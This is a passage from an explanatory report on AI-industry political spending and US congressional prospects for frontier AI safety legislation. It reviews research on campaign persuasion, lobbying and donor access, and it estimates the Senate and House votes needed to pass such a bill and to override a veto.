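The donations may still have had an effect. One way to measure it would be to compare the votes of members who appeared in Public First Action's ads with those of similar members who didn't. That would require a floor vote on frontier safety, which the House had not held by mid-September.

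### What research finds about political money

*The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on this kind of spending (campaign contact and advertising). Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

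They found that campaigning was more persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. This makes the AI networks' decision to spend mostly on primaries look reasonable, even though Public First's biggest bet failed.

Issue ads that ask viewers to call a politician work differently because they are meant to influence the politician. In the closest experiment, Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly selected New Hampshire legislators, who were then more likely to vote for the bill than legislators who got no emails. Emails would probably have less effect on members of Congress, who have full staffs and get thousands of messages a week, than on state legislators who rarely hear from anybody.

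Lobbying has a mixed record too. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between how much money a side had and whether it won. Policy usually stayed the same, because defending an existing policy is much easier than passing a new one. That favours Leading the Future in Congress, because there is no general federal law on frontier AI.

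Donating does seem to help people get meetings in Congress. In another experiment, which Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local people. When the request described the local people as donors, they were three to four times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide. People can use such a meeting to suggest changing a definition or a deadline in a bill, though getting a meeting is not the same as winning a vote.

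In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that business lobbies did best when the public wasn't following the issue. The public now follows the debate over whether to regulate AI, but not details such as who licenses the evaluators or whether a judge must approve an order before a model is taken offline. If Anthropic's influence shows up anywhere in a federal law, it will probably be in clauses on details like these.

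The donations may also have worked by making politicians less afraid. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's super PACs less after November. The prospect of help from Public First's network could have reduced that fear too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the losses by Leading the Future's candidates, which are a simpler explanation.

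### The next Congress

Hashim predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He reports that Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority, and that some mentioned it in their victory speeches. These signals are not a promise to bring a particular bill to the floor, and Republicans control the calendar until January.

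The day after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. That looks achievable, given how many Republicans have already supported some kind of AI safeguard.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. Overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to join them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill anyway, because he hates losing and the AI companies are toning down their opposition. So far,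 though, Trump has accepted only voluntary promises from the companies.
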